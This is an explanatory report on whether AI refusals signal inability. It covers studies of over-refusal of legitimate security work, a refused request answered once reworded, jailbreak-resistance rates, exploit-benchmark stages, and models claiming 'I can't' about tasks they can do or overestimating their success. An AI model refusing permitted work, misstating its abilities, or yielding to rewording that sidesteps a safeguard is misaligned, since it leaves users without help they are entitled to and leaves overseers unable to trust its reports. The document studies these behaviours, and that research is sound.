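Students who mentioned their authorisation got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. Mentioning it may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned to treat it as a warning sign because people trying to get around refusals make the same claim. That lesson would be sensible in some ways, since a model in a chat cannot check who is on the blue team.

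One student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on the network, to train people for a competition, and the model refused. Campbell and colleagues then had the request reworded, replacing "competition try-out" with "challenge" and dropping the mention of "cyber athletes", and the model answered it. Neither the task nor the model's weights had changed. By the standard in the previous section, that one answer is enough to show that the model could already write the program, a fairly simple one, when it refused.

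Rewording lowered the refusal rate across all requests with signs of authorisation from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because a model that generates text with some randomness will answer some refused requests on a second try even if they are unchanged.

Particular words only partly explain refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. One used only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a sign of authorisation. Given a random refused request and a random answered one, it rated the refused one as more likely to be refused 57% of the time, little better than chance. Another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. It ranked such pairs correctly 83% of the time. Refused requests also clustered together. On average,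 32.7% of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% of an answered request's.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful content and take little account of intent or authorisation. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The embeddings show that the meaning of a request predicts a refusal, but Campbell and colleagues didn't measure how close the refused requests were to actual harmful ones, and they leave open what the models have learned to avoid. The second claim has better support, because every student had a legitimate purpose and many still got refusals.

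The exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. A program counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and in a sample of 200 replies it found refusals in 50% where human annotators found them in 35%. Its phrases included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malware might also contain. This could inflate the rates for the topics that come out highest, and might help explain why hardening a system, a purely protective task, has the highest rate of all. The study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation, is based on only about ten conversations, about five of which were refusals.

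Whether a model refuses seems to depend heavily on the topic of the request and how the user words it, and very little on how difficult it is. A model that can write ordinary software can easily explain how a piece of malware survives a restart, yet this is the sort of question that chat assistants refuse.

### "Learned incapacity"

If training can teach a model to say "I can't" about things it can do, the model might start saying it about whole subjects. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, calls this "learned incapacity", after learned helplessness, the psychological finding that animals and people who have suffered something they couldn't control may stop trying to control it even when they later can. A model with learned incapacity would still have an ability but would regularly say it couldn't use it on certain subjects.

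Lee's evidence is one 86-turn conversation in Korean with a commercial assistant that Lee doesn't name. The sensitive subject was the company that made the assistant. The assistant analysed the Korean market for AI hiring tools in detail and criticised other firms freely, but when asked to judge its own maker, it said it had no access to internal documents and no basis for a judgment. When Lee pointed out the contrast, the assistant agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency" from the outside.

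The conversation shows that an assistant can say it can't do something on one subject while doing broadly similar work on others, but it supports little beyond that. Lee picked conversations partly because they contained refusals on sensitive subjects and normal answers elsewhere, so finding that contrast in them isn't a discovery. The tasks also weren't well matched. Anyone can analyse a hiring market from public information, but some of the questions about the assistant's maker concerned hidden rules and motives, and the assistant may have been right that it lacked the documents to answer those. Its admissions are weak evidence too, because Lee pressed it repeatedly on its contradictions, and chat assistants often give way under that kind of pressure.

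Lee also offers a formula for the tendency to refuse: 1 / (1 + e^−β(*A* − *C*)). *A* is the pressure from safety rules and company policy, *C* is the model's competence at the task, and β sets how sharply refusals rise as *A* exceeds *C*. Lee presents the formula as a description of the conversation and doesn't claim that *A* or *C* exists inside the model. Without independent measurements of *A* and *C*, the conversation can't confirm or contradict the formula.

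The paper makes no claim about causes or about how common the pattern is, and leaves replication to others. For a fair test, researchers could borrow the matched prompts of Son and colleagues and ask the same question about the assistant's maker and about a rival company, in many fresh conversations. People who didn't know the study's purpose would label the replies. To show that the incapacity was learned, researchers would also have to compare the model before and after post-training. Until someone does this, "learned incapacity" is a useful name for a possibility. Llama declined to write a password program and then wrote it, which is better evidence that a model can keep an ability it refuses to use.

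### Help withheld without a refusal

Models can also hold back without refusing. In the study by Li and colleagues, 4% of all replies gave users only part of what they wanted. Among the refusals, 39% included substantial, safer help. For instance, a model asked to help break into an account might instead explain how to secure one's own. Some developers train models to do this through an approach called safe completion, in which the model tries to meet the user's underlying need without giving the harmful details.

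Such replies are easy to misread as the limit of a model's knowledge. If the person with the zero-day gets a general explanation of how exploits work, with no code that runs, the model may have been unable to write the code or may have chosen the safer answer. Harding and Sharadin's rule of setting aside replies that aren't attempts is hard to apply here, because a cautious answer looks a lot like a poor attempt, and a tester who gave it a low mark for skill might be measuring caution instead.

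Li and colleagues found that what a model says it will do is also an unreliable guide. Models sometimes say they refuse and then provide the content, or appear to agree and then provide something else. The annotators therefore had to ignore these statements and judge each reply by what it provided.

A user can notice that an answer is partial, but couldn't tell from the conversation when Anthropic was using the hidden safeguard it first put on Fable 5 for requests about building competing language models. In a narrow set of cases, the company would alter the user's request or steer the model without notice. (Steering usually means changing a model's activations as it runs, as Son and colleagues did to produce refusals.) Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card, which is more than 300 pages long. The safeguard would reportedly affect about 0.03% of requests.

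A practical argument for secrecy was that people trying to get around a safeguard can use a visible notice to see exactly when they have set it off, and adjust their wording until they no longer do. To make up for that, a visible safeguard has to catch much more than a hidden one, including more harmless requests.

Anthropic ended the secrecy within about two days, but the secrecy had affected far more people than the safeguard itself. Models often make mistakes in machine-learning code anyway, so anyone who got bad code from Fable 5 had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose.

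## The same model with and without its restrictions

The person with the zero-day read "I can't help with that" and concluded that the model cannot hack. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The assistant refused to write the exploit.
2. A model that was able to write the exploit would have written it.
3. Therefore the model is not able to write the exploit.

People who argue this way seldom state the second premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Reading the reply is enough to check the first premise but not the second, which is about how a model with the ability would respond to such a request.

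One way to test the second premise is to take a model that refuses a task, remove whatever makes it refuse, and see whether it succeeds. Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests close to this in 2026. Anthropic switched off a block outside the weights, so the model itself didn't change. OpenAI trained a model to refuse less, which also changed the model in other ways.

### What ExploitBench measures

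Both companies used ExploitBench, the test of exploits for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that earlier tests often counted a crash as a successful exploit, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. They divide the work into 16 steps in five stages:

| Stage | Steps | What the model has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | 2 | Its program runs the faulty function and the faulty lines |
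| Triggering the flaw | 3 | Its program makes the vulnerable version crash or misbehave in ways the fixed version doesn't |
| Control inside V8's sandbox | 4 | It can locate and forge V8's internal objects, and read and write memory inside the sandbox |
| Control outside the sandbox | 5 | It can find where the main parts of the program sit in memory, and read and write anywhere in it |
| Taking over | 2 | It can make the program jump to an address it didn't know in advance, and run code of the attacker's choosing |

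The sandbox is a fenced-off area of memory that should contain the damage if V8 has a flaw.

The 41 flaws are real ones that people reported in 2024 or later, and V8's normal defences stay on during the test. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. The model gets the source code, debugging tools, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an input that triggers it. Since the patch shows where the flaw is, the test measures skill at exploiting known flaws, not at finding new ones.

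Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time or money because a slow or expensive service would otherwise make a model look less able. The model may submit any number of programs, and it keeps credit for any step it has demonstrated once.

Ordinary programs do the grading, not a language model, so a model gets no credit for a convincing description of an exploit. To check whether the model can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number at some address and runs the model's code to see whether it returns that number. The grader then repeats the check with memory arranged differently, so an address copied from an earlier round won't work.

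A model gets no credit for refusing a test question, so a low score could mean that it failed or that its restrictions kept it from trying. Anthropic ran its tests with all safeguards off, and warns that its scores may not be comparable with public results for models with their normal restrictions.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 has Fable 5's weights without the cybersecurity classifiers. In single uninterrupted attempts, five for each of the 41 flaws, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.44 of the 16 steps. It ran code of its own choosing on more than half of the flaws. It didn't necessarily stop around step ten on most of them, since a model that completed all 16 steps on half of the flaws and only the first five on the other half would average 10.5.

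Fable 5's safeguards, by contrast, flagged 407 of 410 runs of the same test. Anyone who watched those runs and applied the second premise would have concluded that the network behind Fable 5 could not exploit V8. This would have been false for more than half of the flaws, which the same network had exploited without the safeguards.

On the remaining flaws, Mythos 5 did not get as far as running its own code, so the conclusion may have been true of them. But the safeguards flagged nearly every run, so a block didn't show whether the model could exploit the flaw.

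Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8, the usual fallback for flagged requests, in a second version of the test, in which the software running it told the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This raised Mythos 5's average only slightly, to 10.75, while Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Anthropic's other hacking tests show where the difference is largest:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
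| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw in open-source software and causing a memory crash or better (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turning such a flaw into a way to write to memory, or better (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16, with prompts to continue | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Building a full working exploit for Firefox 147 | 88.4% | 8.8% |

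Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were close at reproducing known flaws, but Mythos 5 was ten times as likely to finish a Firefox exploit. The Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not have worked on their own against a normal user. Opus 4.8 often got partial control of the program but failed to turn that into a full exploit. A person who asked Fable 5 for an exploit and got one of these unfinished attempts might take it for the limit of Fable 5's ability, especially if they missed the notice that the app had switched models.

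"Fable 5 can't do this" is closer to the truth as a description of the product. Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance on hacking tasks "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8 and doesn't report separate scores for it. In normal use the product could do worse than Opus 4.8's scores, because Anthropic measured those with Opus 4.8's own safeguards off. It could also do a little better, because Fable 5 works on the task itself until the classifiers flag it. On ExploitBench that happened after an average of 27 of the 300 allowed turns, and the published figures don't show which steps the model had completed by then.

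When Anthropic tested how well the safeguards resist attack, it chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to do 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to do 57% and Fable 5 to do 5%. Fable 5 came last even though it has the same weights as the strongest hacking model Anthropic had evaluated, so these figures don't measure hacking skill.

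Because the weights are identical, the comparison isolates the effect of the restrictions, but it covers only blocks imposed from outside the model. Mythos 5 still has its trained refusals, which evidently didn't keep it from attempting ExploitBench. The second premise needs a different test for refusals that the model writes itself, such as "I can't help with that".

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber

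In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, a programme that gives approved security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. Defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system-level guardrails that normally screen hacking requests. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained further.

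OpenAI sent the models a set of advanced requests, for tasks such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together, and counted how many they completed:

| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with normal guardrails | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

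"Completed" overstates the result. OpenAI describes the measure as how often a model will respond to such requests, so the 95.0% doesn't mean that 95.0% of the answers would work.

Removing the guardrails from Sol made almost no difference, because the model itself still refused. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Sol refused with and without its guardrails, beginning "I can't provide code" both times. GPT-5.5-Cyber also began with "I can't", while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

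Sol with Daybreak Blue access refused 98% of one set of hacking requests. With the same weights and access, it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model, on a different set of hacking tasks, ExploitBench, with the standard 300 turns. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. Sol's performance on ExploitBench suggests that it didn't refuse the requests because it was bad at hacking.

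OpenAI doesn't explain why Sol attempts ExploitBench but refuses a request for a tool that decrypts someone's cookies. One possible reason is that ExploitBench uses a test environment and a flaw with a published fix, whereas the cookie request looks more like preparation for a theft.

How often the models answered requests was a poor guide to their skill on OpenAI's other tests. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at finding unknown flaws and on ExploitGym, a broader test of turning known flaws into exploits. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.5-Cyber was the weakest of the three on that test, although it had answered 57.3% of the advanced requests and Sol only 2.0%.

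This comparison is less clean than Anthropic's because the extra training made GPT-5.6-Cyber refuse less and also improved its skill at several specialised tasks. A sceptic could say that Sol refused the requests because it couldn't fulfil them, and that the extra training gave it the ability.

That is unlikely to explain most of the jump from 2.0% to 95.0%. OpenAI counted responses, and a model needs little skill to respond. Sol's result on ExploitBench also makes it hard to believe that Sol is generally unable to write exploits. But the sceptic may be right about any particular request. OpenAI hasn't shown Sol producing the cookie tool, and writing exploits for V8 doesn't prove that it could. A cleaner experiment would use only examples without hacking code to train Sol to stop refusing.

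Both sets of figures also come from the developers, and each company has reasons to present its restricted model as powerful and its public one as well protected. OpenAI used its own version of ExploitBench, so its percentages shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's. The second premise still fails even if the figures are much too high, because it would hold for Fable 5 only if Mythos 5 couldn't exploit V8 at all. Lee and Brumley found that Mythos 5's predecessor, Mythos Preview, could use 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, although they too had access to that model only through a collaboration agreement. Tests by outside evaluators, discussed later, also found strong hacking skills.

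### How much a refusal should change someone's mind

The second premise is false as a general rule, but a weaker version could be true. Perhaps models that can do a task refuse it less often than models that can't. A refusal would then be some evidence, though not proof, of inability.

The strength of that evidence depends on two probabilities: how likely a refusal is if the model is able to do the task, and how likely it is if the model is unable. Their ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

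odds of ability after the refusal = odds before it × P(refusal if able) / P(refusal if unable)

A refusal makes it less likely that the model has the ability if the ratio is below 1, and more likely if the ratio is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the refusal is no evidence either way, however firmly the assistant words it.

The table works through three cases, using illustrative probabilities that nobody has measured. The 98.5% and the 5% come from the refusal rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's test, but OpenAI didn't sort its requests by whether each model could fulfil them. The figures for models that can't fulfil a request are guesses.

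| Kind of refusal | Refuses if able | Refuses if unable | Ratio | Chance of ability, from 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal of a topic | 98.5% | 97% | 1.02 | 10.1% | 50.4% | 90.1% |
| Refusal that is stricter for abler models | 98.5% | 50% | 1.97 | 18% | 66% | 95% |
| Refusal by a model that normally helps | 5% | 60% | 0.08 | 1% | 8% | 43% |

In the first case, the developer trains or screens every model to refuse exploit requests, whatever the model's skill. If a model receives 1,000 requests that it could fulfil and 1,000 that it couldn't, it refuses 985 of the first group and 970 of the second. So 985 of the 1,955 refusals, or 50.4%, are for tasks it could do. Someone who started with no idea whether the model could write the exploit learns almost nothing about its ability from a refusal.

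Fable 5's blocks fit this case well, and Anthropic's counts allow a rough check. The 410 runs would be ten on each of the 41 flaws. Suppose Mythos 5 can take over V8 on 25 of the flaws (Anthropic says only "more than half"). Then 250 runs were on flaws within the model's ability and 160 were on flaws beyond it. The safeguards missed three runs in all. If all three were among the 160, the safeguards blocked 100% of runs on flaws within the model's ability and 98.1% of the rest, a ratio of 1.02. If all three were among the 250, the rates were 98.8% and 100%, a ratio of 0.99. Either way, someone who gave Mythos 5 a 50% chance of being able to take over V8 with a particular flaw should still be within half a percentage point of 50% after seeing a block.

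Anthropic gave its later Opus 5 nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, although Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. A user whose request for an exploit was blocked couldn't tell from the refusal which of the two underlying models was better at hacking.

In the second case, the refusal is evidence of ability. This can happen when a developer adds strict safeguards only after finding that a model is dangerous, and restricts weaker models less, so that they try and fail. A weak but compliant model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study by Jin and colleagues, attempts tasks it does badly. Unable models therefore refuse less often, which raises the ratio.

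In the third case, the model is free to help and usually does, but often declines when a task is beyond it. People who take "I can't" at face value have this case in mind. Here a single refusal lowers the probability that the model can do the task from 50% to 8%. Someone who had good reason to be 90% sure it could, perhaps from having seen it write similar exploits, should still think it 43% likely after the refusal.

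Five refusals of the same request probably have the same cause, such as one trained habit or one classifier, so the last four add almost no evidence to the first. If each refusal in the second case were independent evidence, five in a row would multiply the odds by 1.97 five times and raise the chance of ability from 50% to about 97%.

### Why GPT-6 Astra refuses more than its weaker predecessor

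OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with strict limits on hacking because it had found that the model was very good at hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests without production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which its rules require stronger safeguards during development and before release.

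OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the older flaws on which it got a perfect score, so the company built another version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these and Sol 5.5%. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in an exploit.

Some of the drop from the original scores may come from harder flaws or different scoring. Still, Sol scored 5.5%, so it would probably have failed to exploit the person's zero-day if that was a new flaw in V8. If they had asked Sol and concluded from its refusal that it couldn't exploit the flaw, they would probably have been right. But the refusal would not have been evidence for that conclusion, because Sol refuses nearly all such requests whether or not it could fulfill them.

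OpenAI's released version of Astra reviews code for security problems and helps patch them, but it refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. At first OpenAI gave access for advanced hacking work only to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, researcher Fouad Matin explained the restriction by saying that without safeguards the same capabilities "could also make attackers more effective". The company accepted that the restriction would also stop some legitimate defensive work. In November it introduced a specialised model for security researchers, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits the researchers set.

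Astra also refuses more often than Sol when people try to trick it. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. The gap may exaggerate the difference, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. But Astra's higher refusal rate is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it trained Astra specifically to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably.

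Astra is better than Sol at hacking, and OpenAI made it refuse more for that reason. Someone who took refusals as a sign of weakness would therefore rank the two models the wrong way round. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside company Irregular reports tests that also put Astra well ahead of Sol, although neither model solved any challenge at the hardest level. If Astra refused a challenge that hard, it might well be unable to solve it too, but the user would see the same refusal as for an easier one.

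Models don't always refuse more as they improve. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, yet it lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 wasn't allowed to do for its users. Developers also loosen restrictions when they find more precise ways to screen requests or decide that a kind of work mostly helps defenders. We therefore can't reliably infer that a model is more capable because it refuses more often.

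### Scoring a model that refuses

When OpenAI tested Astra's knowledge of biology, it accounted for refusals by calculating two scores, one with every refusal counted as wrong and one with every refusal counted as correct. If the model had answered every question, its score would have been between the two.

On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, Astra scored 55.8% with refusals marked wrong and 63.1% with refusals marked right. Even the lower score is far above the 31% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong human expert. On a second test, about errors in laboratory protocols, the two scores were 41.4% and 45.4%, so Astra was below the expert mark of 54% even with refusals marked right.

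Counting refusals as correct can also make a more cautious model look more knowledgeable. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, which raised its adjusted scores. OpenAI says some of the large jumps came mostly from safety training, not greater ability.

The range is useful only when refusals are fairly rare. With its normal guardrails, Sol completed 1.5% of OpenAI's advanced hacking requests and left 98.5% unanswered. Its true success rate could be almost anywhere from 0%, if all its answers were useless and it would have failed the rest, to 100%, if they all worked and it could have done the rest.

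### When a refusal does point to inability

A refusal is good evidence of inability when a model that can do the task would rarely refuse it and one that can't often would. GPT-5.6-Cyber, when an approved researcher uses it through Daybreak Red, meets the first condition fairly well because it responds to most advanced requests. But it might attempt tasks beyond its skill just as readily. If it refused 5% of the tasks it can do and 5% of those it can't, a refusal would not be evidence of inability, and the researcher would learn more by checking whether its code works than whether it refuses.

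The stated reason for a permissive model's refusal can also be useful evidence. If the reason is that the program's source code is missing, the researcher can supply the code and see whether the model then succeeds. A refusal that mentions harm or authorisation suggests one of the first two cases in the table, even from a model with few restrictions, because developers usually leave some limits in place.

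A user can also vary the difficulty of a request while keeping its subject and wording as similar as possible. If a model writes exploits for simple flaws but declines to for harder ones, the subject alone isn't causing the refusals, and difficulty becomes a more likely explanation. If it refuses the simple ones too, the user learns only that it refuses to write exploits. Fable 5 would refuse the simple ones too, since its safeguards flagged almost every ExploitBench run, including those on flaws that the same weights could exploit.

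## What models say about their own abilities

The person with the zero-day could also ask the assistant whether it would be able to write the exploit. The answer is a self-report, a model's own statement about its abilities, limits or chances of success. A model generates a self-report the way it generates any other text, so the report's value as evidence depends on the information it is based on.

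### What a self-report can rest on

A model may base what it says about its own abilities on descriptions of language models in its pre-training text. Most of these descriptions are of earlier models, and none can include test results for the finished model, because it can't be tested until training ends. This matters most when abilities change quickly. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on recent V8 flaws, so an accurate description of Sol's hacking skill would badly understate Astra's.

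Developers can also write descriptions of a model and train it to repeat them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is a common neural network design). The model can say this without inspecting itself, because its developer trained it to. Such a description reflects what the developer knew at the time. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and they may later give the same weights a browser or other tools that the description doesn't mention.

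Developers may also have aims other than accuracy. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which ranks 115 models by how often they deny having preferences or experiences, argues that companies train these denials into them. It also questions whether to trust what the same models say about their capabilities. That is a big step, because a company's reasons for training a fixed answer about consciousness don't apply to whether a model can sort a list, though companies do have reasons to train fixed answers about hacking.

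The system prompt is usually more up to date than what the model learned in training, because the company can change it without retraining the model. It can be a good source for facts about the session, such as which tools are on. However, it describes a product rather than the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5 included a rule that exploits weren't permitted in the Claude app, and a model could restate that rule as "I can't write exploits".

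A self-report could also draw on the model's internal state. As a model processes a question, its activations may contain information about whether it knows the answer. A report based on that information would describe the current model, which a written description may not. Researchers call this kind of reporting introspection and disagree about how much of it models can do.

When someone asks a model whether it can do a particular task, the model can also base its answer on the task itself. It is more likely to fail on a long or unusual problem, but another model could predict that too.

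### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are the easiest self-reports to check. A researcher asks a model for its chance of solving a task, has it attempt the task, and compares the two. Suppose a model does this for five tasks:

| Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Solved |
| B | 85% | Failed |
| C | 80% | Solved |
| D | 70% | Failed |
| E | 60% | Failed |

Calibration is how well predicted success matches actual success. A well-calibrated model solves about 70% of the tasks it gives itself a 70% chance of solving. The forecasts in the table average 77%, but the model solved 40% of the tasks, so it was overconfident by 37 percentage points.

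Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the tasks a model can solve from those it can't. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random forecasts give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has six pairs of a solved task and a failed one. The solved task has the higher forecast in every pair except C and B, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

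A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If we subtract 37 points from every forecast in the table, the average becomes right and the AUROC stays at 0.83. If the model had forecast 40% for every task, its average would also be right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because the forecasts wouldn't distinguish between tasks. Someone who knows how overconfident a model usually is can correct its forecasts for that, but the correction won't improve poor discrimination.

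### Forecasting success at coding

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families in three experiments. In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short Python problems and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. They told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake". In a separate step, they had each model attempt every problem.

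Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts contained some information about which problems they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to discriminate better. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

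The second experiment tested whether models learn from their mistakes. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it didn't. The model could see all its earlier results.

To build the contracts, they took 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Each of the nine contracts could be either kind, and they ran all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences, so half the contracts overall were solvable. They adjusted the problems slightly for two models released later. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that accepted only the solvable ones would earn $4.50 over nine contracts.

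All the models stayed overconfident, giving average forecasts above 50% even after they had failed about half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little but accepted far fewer contracts, reaching the ideal acceptance rate of about 50% by the fifth contract. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 greatly increased their profits by accepting fewer contracts.

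The models became only slightly better at telling contracts they could complete from ones they would fail. Declining contracts at random wouldn't have raised profits, because half of the remaining contracts would still have failed. These models must already have been able to tell the two kinds apart to some extent, and they earned more once they acted on it. But every model could solve the solvable problems and none could solve the others, so a model could do well just by recognising which problems are generally hard, without knowing anything about its own strengths.

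Each model usually accepted a contract when its forecast chance of success was above a fairly steady threshold. This is some evidence that the forecasts, though too high, reflect information the models use to make decisions.

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs faults in real software projects. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call they forecast again whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first they got better at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but they later became worse at this than when they started, because their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and then caught up on the tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the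 ten at the tasks, became substantially less overconfident.

Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could have used it to solve a short problem before forecasting. The third experiment included models that reason at length, and these did no better than the others.

None of the tasks involved hacking, but Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can alert the target, so an AI agent that can predict its own failures is more useful to an attacker.

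### Do newer models forecast better?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate copy of the same model, which could read files but not run code, made each forecast either before the work began or after reading the finished code change.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
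|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models forecast at least twice their real success rate. Seeing the finished work didn't make them better at telling successes from failures, and may have made them worse. The differences are too small to be sure of with 100 tasks, but they are in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible piece of code distracts the model from how hard the task was.

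Overconfidence wasn't universal, however. Opus 4.5's average forecast of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But its forecasts fell by similar amounts on tasks it went on to solve and tasks it failed, so the model became less confident without getting any better at predicting which tasks it would solve.

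In October 2026, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, reported forecasts for jobs on a computer's command line, such as configuring systems and repairing code. They compared GLM-5.2, a leading model whose weights are public, with two much smaller models:

| Model | Overconfidence on the easier test | Overconfidence on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
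| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

They also calculated Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better. On the easier test, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. Forecasting 50% for every task can't score worse than 0.25, so it would have scored better than any of the small models.

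A single forecast by a model of its own success can be uninformative. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its low forecast was a useful warning. But it later rated 31 of those 32 attempts as successes.

The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the number of attempts. On the easier test, Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast of its chance of success was about 80%, but it succeeded in only 42% of single attempts. With 32 attempts per task, it solved 85% of the tasks at least once. The forecast was therefore far too high for one attempt and about right for 32, though the close match is probably a coincidence.

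### Asking a model to rate its skill

People often ask models broader questions, such as "How good are you at this kind of work?" *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested models' self-ratings on 31 datasets from fields including medicine, finance and transport. Each row of data described a person or item, and the models had to predict one fact about it, such as whether a patient has diabetes, from the rest of the row. Before showing a model any rows, the researchers described the task and asked it to rate its confidence or predict its own score.

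In one study, the self-ratings of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had little or no relation to how well the models did. GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, was a partial exception. All four are old, so the study doesn't show how well current models rate themselves.

For all four models, the researchers learned more from the predictions than from the self-ratings. A model tended to do better on datasets where its predictions varied more from row to row. This spread accounted for 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across datasets and 27% in Llama's. Researchers can measure this spread without knowing the correct answers.

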